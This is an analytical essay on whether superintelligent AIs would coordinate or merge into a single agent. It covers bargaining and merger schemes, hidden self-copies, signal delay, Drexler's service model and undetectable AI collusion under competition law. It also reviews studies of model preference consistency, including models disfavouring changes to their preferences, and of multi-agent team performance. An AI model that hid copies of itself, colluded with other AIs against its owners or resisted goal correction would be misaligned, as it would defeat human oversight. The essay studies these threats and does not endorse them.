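Hidden information can eliminate the range of acceptable splits. Suppose A has a secret weapon and puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B, unaware of the weapon, puts its own at 0.5. A now demands at least 64 units and B at least 40, but there are only 100 to share. With these war losses, no split satisfies both once their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 1.25. A could reveal the weapon, but B might then find a defence against it. B also can't take A's word, because a weaker A would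 have the same reason to claim it had a weapon.

AIs might have better ways to share such information than states do. Joint inspectors like those Shulman proposed could examine both arsenals and report only the odds of victory, provided neither side could tamper with the inspectors or hide weapons from them. Andrew Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems of sharing control of an AI, because each party can gain by exaggerating how well it would do without a deal. He also suggests that a party could give up some of its weight in exchange for information the other holds.

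The commitment problem can arise even when both AIs know everything. Suppose A and B agree to a lottery for all 100 units, which A has a 60% chance of winning. A would get 60 units on average and B would get 40, so both prefer the lottery to war. But if A loses, it gets nothing, while a war would still be worth 48 units to it. Unless something prevents A from fighting, B has no reason to trust the agreement.

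Changes in strength cause similar trouble. Suppose the AIs will use the energy next year, and A's chance of winning a war will have risen from 0.6 to 0.9 by then. A will be able to get 72 units by fighting, so B can expect no more than 28, which is less than the 32 it can get by fighting today. A would like to promise B 40 units, but it will be tempted to break that promise once it is stronger. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts of power underlie several kinds of bargaining breakdown between states. AIs that improve quickly could produce such shifts often.

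The Second World War is a human example of distrust preventing a deal. Fearon, in *Fighting rather than bargaining*, notes that from January 1943 the Allies demanded unconditional surrender, largely because they did not believe a deal with Hitler would be enforceable. He also notes that long conflicts often end in negotiated settlements, which suggests that distrust does not always prevent a deal.

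A merger addresses the commitment problem by leaving neither side with the means to break the agreement. The AIs would agree on a design, build the successor at a site that both monitored, transfer their assets to it, and shut down. Dai thought it would be much easier to check a new AI during construction than to prove what code an existing one is running. The AIs would also need to ensure that neither lost by transferring its assets first. They could do this by programming the successor so that if one AI held back its assets, the successor would act exactly as the other AI would.

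The AIs would still have to trust the chips, the factory and the monitoring equipment. Software is also easy to copy, so either AI could hide a version of itself that kept its old goal. The hidden copy would need electricity and hardware to act, so it would be much less dangerous if the successor controlled the power stations and data centres. But it could wait for a chance to regain them, and neither side could easily prove that no such copy existed. A trusted outsider could help with inspections, but Dai noted that there might be no such outsider once only two large groups remained. He was discussing minds that modify themselves to share a goal, and thought this problem might stop them just short of becoming a singleton.

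### Goals inside a neural network

The formula U = wA + (1 − w)B assumes that each AI has a utility function that someone can write down or at least consult. In current models, any goals are encoded somewhere in billions of weights. Two AIs could exchange all their weights and still learn little about each other's goals, and they might not even know their own goals precisely.

Two AIs might be able to merge without writing their goals down. If each could find the part of its network that scores outcomes, they could train a successor on a weighted average of their scores. They could also both judge a large number of proposed plans and train the successor on their combined judgements. With either method, the successor might learn something that matched the intended goal only during training. Human developers face much the same problem when they try to give a model the goals they intend. The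 AIs would also have to agree on a common scale for their scores, and each could gain by overstating how much it cared about an outcome.

Competition might favour AIs whose goals are easy to separate and inspect, because they could merge with one another and gain an advantage over AIs that could not. But they would need to be nearly as capable as the rest, and nobody has established that they would be. If intelligence works best when goals and knowledge are thoroughly mixed, the AIs that can merge most easily may be too weak to compete.

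### Disagreement about the facts

Harsanyi's third condition is that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) note that his result relies on known, objective probabilities for every risk, which limits where it applies. Two superintelligences that had studied different data, or started from different assumptions, might still disagree about the probabilities after long discussion.

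Dai illustrated the difficulty with a safe. Two AIs have different guesses at its combination, and each is 90% confident in its own. An attempt costs one dollar, which is worth 2 units of utility if spent elsewhere, and each AI values the contents at 3 units. Separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from its attempt, so both try. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance. It would expect only 1.35 units from an attempt, so it would not try. The original AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

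Agreement can also be misleading when beliefs differ. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel. Each would much rather call it off than lose, but each is at least 85% sure that he will win. A rule that respects every unanimous preference would endorse the duel, although at least one of them must be badly mistaken. Earlier research had shown that a group generally cannot respect all such preferences and still combine its members' beliefs into one set of beliefs and their goals into one set of goals. The paper avoids this conflict by requiring the group to follow its members' shared preferences only on gambles whose probabilities they all agree on. The group's beliefs and goals then both become weighted combinations of the members' own. That may be sensible for a society, but the two AIs in Dai's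 example would reject averaged beliefs.

A successor can instead settle the disagreement with a bet. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, while Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, but Critch and Russell prove that no robot that gives Alice's and Bob's goals fixed weights can carry it out.

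The solution is to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot then observes. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice's goal now counts nine times as much as Bob's, so the robot gives her the whole cake. Critch proved that a policy must follow this pattern if no other policy would be better for both parties by their own beliefs. Such a policy uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party, and it shifts weight towards the better predictor.

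If superintelligence B repeatedly gave the observed events half the probability that superintelligence A gave them, A's weight relative to B's would double each time, growing about a thousandfold after ten observations. A successor built to serve both AIs' goals might therefore end up serving almost only one. Both AIs could accept this in advance, since each would expect to be the better predictor. The proof assumes that the AIs know each other's beliefs and have already failed to persuade each other. If they can still learn from each other, they may do better to exchange evidence before settling on weights.

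### Will merging arrive suddenly?

Some researchers object that the merger argument assumes perfect coordination arrives all at once. No AIs have yet merged in the way Dai described, and their ability to coordinate will probably improve by degrees. On this view, power would concentrate gradually, and people would have time to notice the harm and respond. AIs may take over most important decisions when they coordinate only modestly better than humans do. They would then still have reason to rely on laws, compromise and trade, because war harms even the stronger side.

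The usual response is that slow progress can still end in a single agent, even if AIs can't merge at first. Gradual progress can also produce sudden changes in behaviour. Suppose the only alternative to merging is a war in which A and B would lose 20 units of resources between them. If building and checking a successor takes 25 units, they gain nothing by merging. If better methods reduce that to 15, merging suddenly becomes worthwhile. Different AIs would reach this point at different times, so the world might still change slowly. The objection therefore gives some reason to expect warning signs, but people would have to recognise them and be able to act on them.

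### When merging would beat contracts

AIs that stay separate could usually make contracts instead of going to war. Merging saves resources only if it takes fewer than the contracts would have used. Suppose a merger takes 15 units of resources, while bargaining, monitoring and enforcement under contracts take 1 unit a year. The merger breaks even after 15 years. But an AI that discounts future gains by 10% a year would value the yearly saving at only about 10 units in total, even if it continued forever, so it would keep its contracts. Merging is therefore most attractive to patient AIs that expect to deal with each other constantly.

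The successor also has to keep the agreed goal. If its goal changed as it learned, its creators would have to leave a supervisor behind, and the agency costs that Dai hoped to avoid would return. The merger must also preserve whatever the AIs gained from being separate, such as independent checks on each other's mistakes.

An AI could also cover more of the economy without merging. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai pointed out that copies of a single AI could run businesses much larger than human companies, even if the AI had no explicit utility function and its copies all served one person. An AI may find it simpler to buy a rival's factories and run them with its own copies than to combine its goals with the rival's, although the rival would have to be willing to sell.

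Better verification would also make contracts easier to enforce. If A and B can build a successor and be sure of its goals, they can probably build a smaller machine whose only task is to enforce their agreements. They would keep their separate goals and most of their property, and would not need to settle every future disagreement through a single formula. A full merger would have an advantage mainly when the AIs faced so many unforeseen, closely connected decisions that no contract could cover them. If the smaller machine controlled security and territory everywhere and nobody could overthrow it, it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even though A and B had never merged.

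## What could keep a superintelligence divided?

Even if every part of a superintelligence had the same goals, the parts would still have to communicate, and no signal travels faster than light. Competition could also preserve different kinds of AI, engineers could build separate services instead of one agent, and rival owners could refuse to combine their systems.

### Signal delay

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a signal takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, 20,000 km away. People on a phone call barely notice that delay, but it would be a long wait for a much faster mind. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a brain emulation that could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon if it ran at 10,000 times human speed, and do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day at a million times.

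The amount of thinking such a mind could do during a delay grows in proportion to its speed. At a million times human speed, it could do as much thinking in 0.1 seconds as a human does in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

| Path of the signal | Actual delay, one way | At 10,000 times human speed | At 1,000,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 km of fibre between buildings** | 5 microseconds | 0.05 seconds | 5 seconds |
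| **Far side of the Earth, by fibre** | 100 milliseconds | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| **Earth to Moon** | 1.3 seconds | 3.6 hours | 15 days |
| **Sun to Earth** | 8.3 minutes | 58 days | 16 years |

A question and its answer take twice as long. The million-fold speed-up is only an illustration, but faster hardware would make the problem worse. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, says that electronic components are ten million times as fast as neurons, but that signals between them travel only about two million times as fast as nerve signals. Thinking could therefore speed up five times more than communication. The researcher Anders Sandberg (2018) notes that computing power seems far from any fundamental limit, while communication speed has already reached one.

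*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) describes a constraint on locality, which means that the distance between an agent's main computing elements limits how quickly it can respond as a whole. A human brain takes about 100 milliseconds to respond to something, partly because of its size and the speed of its nerves. A mind that responded a million times faster would have 100 nanoseconds, in which light travels 20 metres along a fibre, so its most tightly connected part would have to fit inside a building. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* (2015), a post on Sandberg's blog, calculates that a planet-sized computer could complete only about 25 cycles a second if a signal had to cross the whole machine in each one. Each region could do an enormous amount of work between cycles, but without receiving signals from the other side.

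Distant parts must therefore make some decisions alone. If a fault in an Australian power grid must be handled within 20 milliseconds, a controller in Europe can't do it, because the damage will be done before news of the fault arrives. One reply to the forum post *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* points out that the speed of light already affects electronic markets, where machines make decisions extremely fast.

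Most decisions are less urgent. According to another reply to the same post, an AI doesn't have to mind waiting unless the delay leaves it worse off. A power station takes years to build however fast its designer thinks, so a 100-millisecond delay between the designer and the building site makes no difference. European empires in the age of sail held together although letters took months, partly because armies could not travel much faster than letters. Delay forces parts of an AI to decide alone only when events move faster than the signals between them. That could happen often if other fast AIs are involved.

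A part of a superintelligence that makes decisions alone can still pursue the same goals as the rest. Signals take between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so a rover there has to steer around some rocks without help, but it still goes where its operators want. Copies of one AI could do this more easily because each could work out what the others would do with the information they all share, and would lack only recent news from where the others are. Takahashi suggests that an AI could place copies in distant locations in advance and have them communicate using predictions of what will happen next.

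Delay is more likely to divide goals if the copies keep learning. A copy running at a million times human speed would gain the equivalent of about 2,700 years of human experience in a day without contact. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* compares communication delays with the speed of thought, and suggests that human cultures have begun to converge now that a message can cross the world in 200 to 300 milliseconds. To very fast minds on different continents, those messages would seem as slow as letters. The copies could freeze their weights to limit drift, but they would then learn less, which is part of the drawback of shared values that Hanson described. They could also check in every second to compare what they had learned, instead of going a day without contact. So on Earth, delay alone is unlikely to give copies different goals. Copies around different stars would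 wait years for a reply, so they would have much less opportunity to correct one another.

### Two limits on agreement between computers

Signals can also fail to arrive. Takahashi uses two results from computer science to show how this affects an AI spread over many sites.

The CAP theorem concerns information that a system stores in more than one place. Its initials stand for three properties:

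1. Consistency: every site's answers reflect the latest change, wherever it was made.
2. Availability: every working site answers every request.
3. Partition tolerance: the system keeps working when broken links cut some sites off from others.

The computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed in 2000 that no distributed system can guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of broken links all at once, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it two years later. Suppose data centres in London and Tokyo share a record showing 10 megawatts of spare power. The link between them breaks, and a customer at each site asks for all 10. If both sites approve the request, they have committed 20 megawatts and the record is no longer consistent. If London waits until the link returns, the record stays consistent but London is unavailable in the meantime. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this choice,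 because London can't find out what Tokyo has approved while the link is down.

The sites face this choice only while the link is down, and planning can limit the harm. They could agree in advance that each may promise up to 5 megawatts. Both could then answer immediately without ever promising too much, although London might turn away a customer who wanted 6 megawatts while Tokyo was using none. With a third site, any two that could still communicate could keep working while the isolated one waited.

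In 1985, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson published the FLP impossibility result, which concerns programs that must agree on yes or no when messages can take any length of time and one program may crash. No set of rules without an element of chance can guarantee that the programs still running will reach agreement in a finite time, because they cannot tell a crashed program from a slow one. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, but if they go ahead without it, it may turn out to be running and to have decided differently. The proof shows that some starting positions leave the outcome open, and that an unlucky order of messages can keep it open indefinitely.

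Engineers routinely get around this. They can set a deadline for replies and have the other programs treat any program that misses it as crashed. This works as long as the network eventually behaves normally for long enough. They can also let the programs make some random choices, which reduces the chance of never agreeing to zero. Takahashi accepts that a system can often avoid both difficulties by waiting for a fault to clear. He concludes from the theorems that a distributed system can guarantee only a limited speed of response, so an AI could not keep gaining on its rivals just by running more copies.

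Neither theorem involves goals, and both apply equally to a single bank's database. They rule out a worldwide mind whose parts are always up to date, always ready to act and unaffected by broken links, but they allow one whose parts share a plan and decide local matters themselves. Rival AIs would face the same limits whenever they tried to act together, so the theorems give no inherent advantage to a world of many agents.

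### Could competition preserve many kinds of agent?

In nature, competition often preserves variety because one type's success can create openings for others, though among AIs it might eliminate all but the best kind. A predator that becomes too good at catching one kind of prey runs short of food, and the prey that survive tend to be those with defences against it. When how well a type does depends on how common it is, biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

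AI models could face something similar. Suppose two models, A and B, compete to run data centres. A earns 10 units per site and B earns 6, but attackers concentrate on the commoner model, because one flaw lets them into every site that uses it. Each model therefore loses 8 units multiplied by its share of the sites. If A's share is a, the earnings per site are

- A: 10 − 8a
- B: 6 − 8(1 − a)

The two models earn the same amount, 4 units each, when A's share is 75%. If A's share rises to 90%, A earns 2.8 units and B earns 5.2, so owners start switching to B. Stronger competition returns the mix to 75% and 25% sooner, but it doesn't eliminate B. This result depends on A's advantage being fairly small. If B earned only 1 unit before any attacks, A would still earn more than B at a 100% share, by 2 units to 1, and B would disappear.

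Some researchers argue that general intelligence gives this kind of overwhelming advantage. People can't outrun a tiger or outswim a dolphin, but they build cars and submarines and dominate both animals. An AI that was better at everything that depends on thinking could likewise copy whatever its competitors did well. In the example, the owner of A could run B on a quarter of its own sites. Both models would survive under the control of a single agent, so selection can preserve many kinds of program without preserving many independent agents.

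Whether the independent agents survive depends on what these researchers call the "internalization gap", the benefit of independent minds that a single system can't reproduce by running similar minds inside itself. Suppose an outside reviewer would find 30 errors in a superintelligence's plans, while its best internal reviewer would find 20 of them. If finding each error is worth 1 unit, the gap is 10 units. An internal reviewer might do worse because it shares the designer's blind spots, or because the system can rewrite it when its criticism is inconvenient. A system might narrow the gap by letting some parts work on their own for long periods and absorbing their discoveries later. Even a large gap would not guarantee outsiders a place. If contracts and secrecy made the outside reviewer 15 units more expensive than the internal one, the superintelligence would do better without the outside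 reviewer.

The case for one all-purpose intelligence has weak points. Beyond some level of intelligence, the energy spent on extra thinking might be more useful elsewhere. Some advantages also come from position rather than skill. An AI could know exactly how the owner of a valley's only dam makes money and still not own the dam. Those who already hold land, licences or political office might keep them for a long time against cleverer competitors.

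A generalist may also cost too much to run. *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AI's* accepts that a generalist might eventually be able to imitate any specialist, but argues that the more efficient system will win in practice. Its example is chess, where dedicated engines far surpassed the best human players while ChatGPT was still making illegal moves. General-purpose models have since taken over many jobs that once needed specialised ones, which weakens the argument. Where a specialist remains cheaper, a general AI can use it as a tool, much as a person uses a calculator. The expense of running a generalist is a good reason to expect specialised programs, but it doesn't determine who will control them.

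### AI as a collection of services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler thinks it is misleading to picture a superintelligence as an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a task with limited scope, time and resources. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, including developing new services. His standard example is a translation system, which might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, law and chemistry, but turns one text into another and then stops. It has no reason to seek power, because nothing that happens after it finishes affects how well it did the task.

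Drexler argues that research services could improve AI as fast as the self-rewriting AI in the usual story of runaway improvement. They would design better components for other systems, and no agent would need to modify itself. He also expects people to keep the most important decisions. Split-second reactions may be an advantage on a battlefield or in a stock market, so commanders and traders have a reason to give AI tactical control. Strategic decisions are usually slower and have higher stakes, so people can take advice from AI systems and still choose for themselves.

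Drexler calls the case for treating any system of capable AI agents as one agent "extraordinarily weak". Each AI service might satisfy the usual conditions for rational choice, but those conditions are so easy to meet that even a system that never does anything meets them. A group of rational agents also doesn't necessarily act as one rational agent. Game theory has many examples of rational players who reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. Services can also have opposing jobs, as when one proposes designs and another looks for faults in them. A client can consult either separately, which would make no sense if they were one agent.

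His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares this arrangement to a space programme. Competing teams draw up plans, officials choose among them, other teams carry out limited tasks within a budget, and monitors report problems. No single person understands or controls the whole project, but the spacecraft still reaches the Moon. AI systems could fill most of these roles while people kept the power to choose. The essay argues that systems trained differently and given opposing roles would find it hard to collude. It accepts that instrumental convergence would apply to an AI that persistently pursued an unlimited goal, but claims that developers can build very capable systems without such goals.

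Drexler's argument shows that a superintelligence doesn't have to be one agent, but people might still make it one because a single agent is more useful. Drexler concedes that services could be combined into a unified agent, and that one might emerge without anyone intending it.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo developed this objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), arguing that many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his reply, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. People also use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If a thousand services all need memory, planning and knowledge of the world, it may be cheaper to build one system that has them and can learn new tasks quickly.

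Some system would also have to decide which services to use and in what order. Ngo thought this overseer would be the hardest part to keep bounded, because it would need broad knowledge and would have to follow complicated plans to the end. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Drexler might divide the overseer into smaller services as well. The remaining disagreement is whether a divided overseer could compete with a unified one, which neither writer could test in 2019.

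Later developments have favoured parts of both views. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, credits him with expecting millions of AIs instead of one huge system, but argues that he missed the importance of foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. In its imaginary example, automating 100 tasks separately costs $1 trillion each, or $100 trillion in total, while building a general model for $999 billion and adapting it to each task for $1 billion costs about $1.1 trillion. Developers may still shrink the adapted models to make them cheaper to run, so the economy could contain many specialised AIs. But most of them would be adapted from a few general models and might inherit the same faults or goals, which makes collusion easier than it would be between the differently trained systems Drexler had in mind.

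*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them. An investor may well prefer an AI that maximizes profit with little supervision over a set of services that needs a manager. Anyone who hopes to take control before others can prepare has a stronger reason to build a unified agent. Drexler's arrangement could therefore work well technically and still not last, unless most of the people able to build unified agents decided not to.

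### Rival owners, rival states and competition law

Human institutions could keep AIs apart even if technology favoured unity. An owner who controls an AI's hardware, passwords and instructions can set it to work against a competitor's AI and forbid it to share information. Takahashi lists political causes, such as international treaties, among the reasons AI development might stall before any one system could dominate, though he doesn't think they would rule out a later singleton.

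Having different owners keeps AIs divided only as long as the AIs do what their owners want. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* predicts that only a few firms will supply the leading foundation models, because training one costs so much and customers have little use for a model that is far behind. A thousand companies might then use copies of just three models. If training had given the copies of each model a shared goal that mattered more to them than their owners' instructions, there could in effect be three groups of AIs rather than a thousand.

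States have stronger reasons to keep their systems separate. A government that ran its army or power grid on a rival's AI would have to trust that the rival had not hidden instructions in it. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that states also have reasons to cooperate without uniting. No state can be confident of winning a race for dominance, since it does not know what the others are building in secret or how a conflict between AIs would end. Advanced AI might also make resources so plentiful that each state would be content with a share.

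The essay's argument about shares assumes that each doubling of a state's resources is worth the same to it. Suppose a state holds half the world's resources and the total is about to grow 1,000-fold. Its resources will grow 1,000-fold if it keeps its half and 1,800-fold if it seizes 90%, a difference of less than one doubling. If a failed attempt would leave it with only what it has today, it should attempt the seizure only when its chance of success is above about 92%. The essay admits that security complicates this, because a state that fears attack may care more about having more than its rival than about how much it has, and may not feel safe if its rival holds the other half.

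Competition law could also help keep AIs divided, though mainly those of different firms. In the United States and the European Union, competitors may not agree to fix prices or divide up markets, and regulators can block mergers that would greatly reduce competition. Courts can also break up a monopoly, as the US Supreme Court did with Standard Oil in 1911. If AIs from two rival companies agreed on what to charge for electricity, the companies could be prosecuted.

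The same laws barely restrict coordination inside a single company. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't illegally conspire with each other, because they are in effect one enterprise. A firm may therefore have a million instances coordinate as closely as it likes, and a firm that grows by making better products usually breaks no law. Governments can also exempt a national champion, or combine several companies' projects for security reasons. Regulators would find it especially hard to detect the kind of merger Dai described, in which separate minds each adopt the same combined goal. Two companies whose AIs merged this way would keep their own shareholders, offices and names, and the AIs might never need to exchange a message about prices.

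## Do today's AI systems act as one?

Current AI systems are not superintelligent, but researchers can use them to test some assumptions behind the arguments about unity. These assumptions are that a model has goals stable enough for its copies to share, that many agents achieve more together than one agent could, and that agents will start to cooperate without anyone telling them to.

### How consistent is a single model?

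Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options swapped, because a model might favour whichever came first.

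They then looked for a set of scores that would explain each model's choices. A model doesn't always give the same answer, so each event's score is a bell curve with an average μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model chooses event x over event y is

P = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the standard function that converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If the averages are one unit apart and the square root equals 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. When scores like these predict a model's choices well, its choices follow something close to a single ranking.

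The scores fitted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also rarely made circular choices, preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model choosing at random would do this a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three events are circular. The largest models did it less than 1% of the time. Their scores for gambles also came closer to the average of the scores for the possible results, the property that Harsanyi's theorem about merged goals requires.

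Models may not act on the preferences they state. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest score just over 60% of the time. That is much better than chance, but the rankings often failed to predict the models' answers even though the models only had to name a choice, not carry it out.

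More capable models also had more similar scores. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much of the same data. If the trend continued, AIs from rival companies would have less to compromise on in a merger. But similar scores don't guarantee compatible goals. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The study doesn't settle whether this is an indexical goal, which could divide copies of GPT-4o, or concern for the model as a whole. Larger models also gave lower scores to futures in which their preferences had changed, which might make them reluctant to accept a compromise goal. However, the study found no evidence that current models actively resist such changes.

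Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a different question: when a model fails, does it fail in the same way each time? They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose an AI is meant to keep a room at 20°C. If it always sets the heating to 24°C, its squared error is 16, all of which comes from bias. A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would fail this way. If it instead chooses 16°C half the time and 24°C the other half, its average is correct, but variance alone gives it the same squared error. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

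The researchers gave several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Harder questions take longer, which might have explained this result, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors in the long attempts were much more incoherent, although the long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones.

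Among the Qwen3 models, larger versions made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as incoherent as those of smaller versions, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of several sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Increasing the models' size reduced their bias much faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the goal before they learned to pursue it consistently.

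Larger models can behave less erratically overall even if variance makes up a larger share of their error. Suppose a small model has an error of 40, of which 20 is variance, and a larger one has an error of 10, of which 8 is variance. Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 50% to 80% even though variance falls from 20 to 8.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues measured which events a model says it prefers, using one-letter answers. Hägele and colleagues measured how reliably models complete tasks, many of which require long chains of reasoning. Their measure of bias required a correct answer to compare against, so their results provide little evidence about any goals a model might have beyond the task. Together, the studies suggest that large models have fairly stable stated preferences but carry out long tasks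 unreliably.

Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They are extrapolating a long way from models that were already behind the best available ones by the time of the July 2026 incident described below. Their inference also assumes that developers train models towards the right objective. They warn that if the objective is wrong, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as more capable models eliminate other kinds.

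A collective can also be more consistent than its members. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, to about one thirty-second with 32 answers. Copies of one model evidently don't all make the same mistakes on hard questions, so a vote among them can help. Averaging doesn't reduce bias, so an error or goal that all the copies share would remain. It is also impractical for irreversible actions, such as shutting down a power grid, because an AI can't repeat them and average the results. It could, however, draw up 32 plans and compare them before it acts.

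### When do teams of agents beat one agent?

Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new kinds of AI and AI that improves itself. Experiments can show what a small team of agents gains by working together, but only if they compare the team with a single agent that gets a similar amount of computation. Five agents that hold a discussion use far more computation than one agent that answers once, and might do better for that reason alone.

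Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, illustrates the problem with an experiment by Choi and colleagues. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A simple majority vote among the five agents' opening answers was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate used extra computation and made the result worse.

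A fair comparison can require many more than five answers. Suppose there are K agents and T rounds, each agent reads the others' latest messages before every new round, and r is the fraction of the tokens in one attempt that the model writes itself. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.) The debate then uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate attempts. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, this comes to 10 + 10 = 20. The second term grows with roughly the square of the number of agents, because everyone reads everyone else's messages.

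Across nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that teams of AI models scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single models that made several attempts or had a matched budget. In 123 comparisons, teams beat a single attempt and were also tested against repeated attempts. They did no better than the repeated attempts in 53 of those comparisons.

Information theory helps explain this. If all the agents have read the same material, their messages can't add information about the answer, so talking is just one way to use more computation. Agents that know different things have more to gain. Suppose three agents each toss a coin in private and have to say whether the total number of heads is odd. Any two of them together can only guess, but all three together know the answer. Even so, agents may fail to use the facts they hold between them. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test with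 an openly available model, agents that each held different facts debated a question with four possible answers and scored below random guessing. Groups of people often fail at such "hidden profile" problems too.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts in sequence. Each team as a whole had the same allowance of reasoning tokens as the single agent. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions. Two agents that debated averaged 38.0%, and a planner with a chain of workers averaged 37.6%. The single agent was best or statistically level with the best at every allowance except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too small for either the single agent or the teams to reason usefully.

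Tran and Kiela argue that when one agent passes a summary to another, it can lose information but can't add any. A single agent that has read everything should therefore do at least as well as a team. This assumes that the agent uses everything it has read, but current models often overlook relevant details in long or cluttered documents. A team whose members each read a smaller part may catch up or occasionally do better.

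Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams of agents with a single agent on a wider range of practical tasks. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams the agents worked separately and an aggregator joined their results. In others a central agent gave directions, in others all the agents talked to one another, and some teams combined these last two arrangements. Each team had the same maximum number of reasoning steps as the single agent. The table gives the change in average score compared with the single agent for five of the six sets of tasks.

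| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| **Financial analysis** | +81% | +57% |
| **Finding information on the web** | +9% | −35% |
| **Office tasks** | +6% | −11% |
| **Fixing software** | −2% | −15% |
| **Planning in the game Minecraft** | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, the single agent averaged 34.9% and a centrally directed team averaged 63.1%. On the remaining set, which involved operating a computer with typed commands, agents that worked separately did 2% better than one agent, and a centrally directed team did 19% worse.

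Financial analysis gained so much because the work is easy to divide. A single agent searched the news and company filings one after another and ran out of steps before it had looked deeply into either, while a team could follow several lines of research at once. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check supplies that everyone could already see, so only the third had necessary work to do. The agents' messages to each other also used up steps they needed for the work.

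Teams also tended to lose their advantage on tasks that a single agent already completed more than about 45% of the time. A simple model from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows how this can happen. Suppose that in each round of discussion, an agent with the wrong answer has a 20% chance of switching to the right one, and an agent with the right answer has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one. If half the agents start out right, the next round raises the share to 55%. If 80% start out right, it falls to 76%, because there are more correct agents to mislead. The share stays the same if it starts at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%. The calculation assumes these chances don't depend on how many other agents are right, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

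Central direction helped contain mistakes. Agents that worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a central agent that checked results. This measure is based on the extra work caused by coordination failures. The practical difference was smaller, since teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

Teams can also become too large to be efficient. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use by groups of agents that built web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in groups of about eight and rose in larger groups, as coordination took up more of the work. The best size would presumably differ for other tasks or with better forms of communication.

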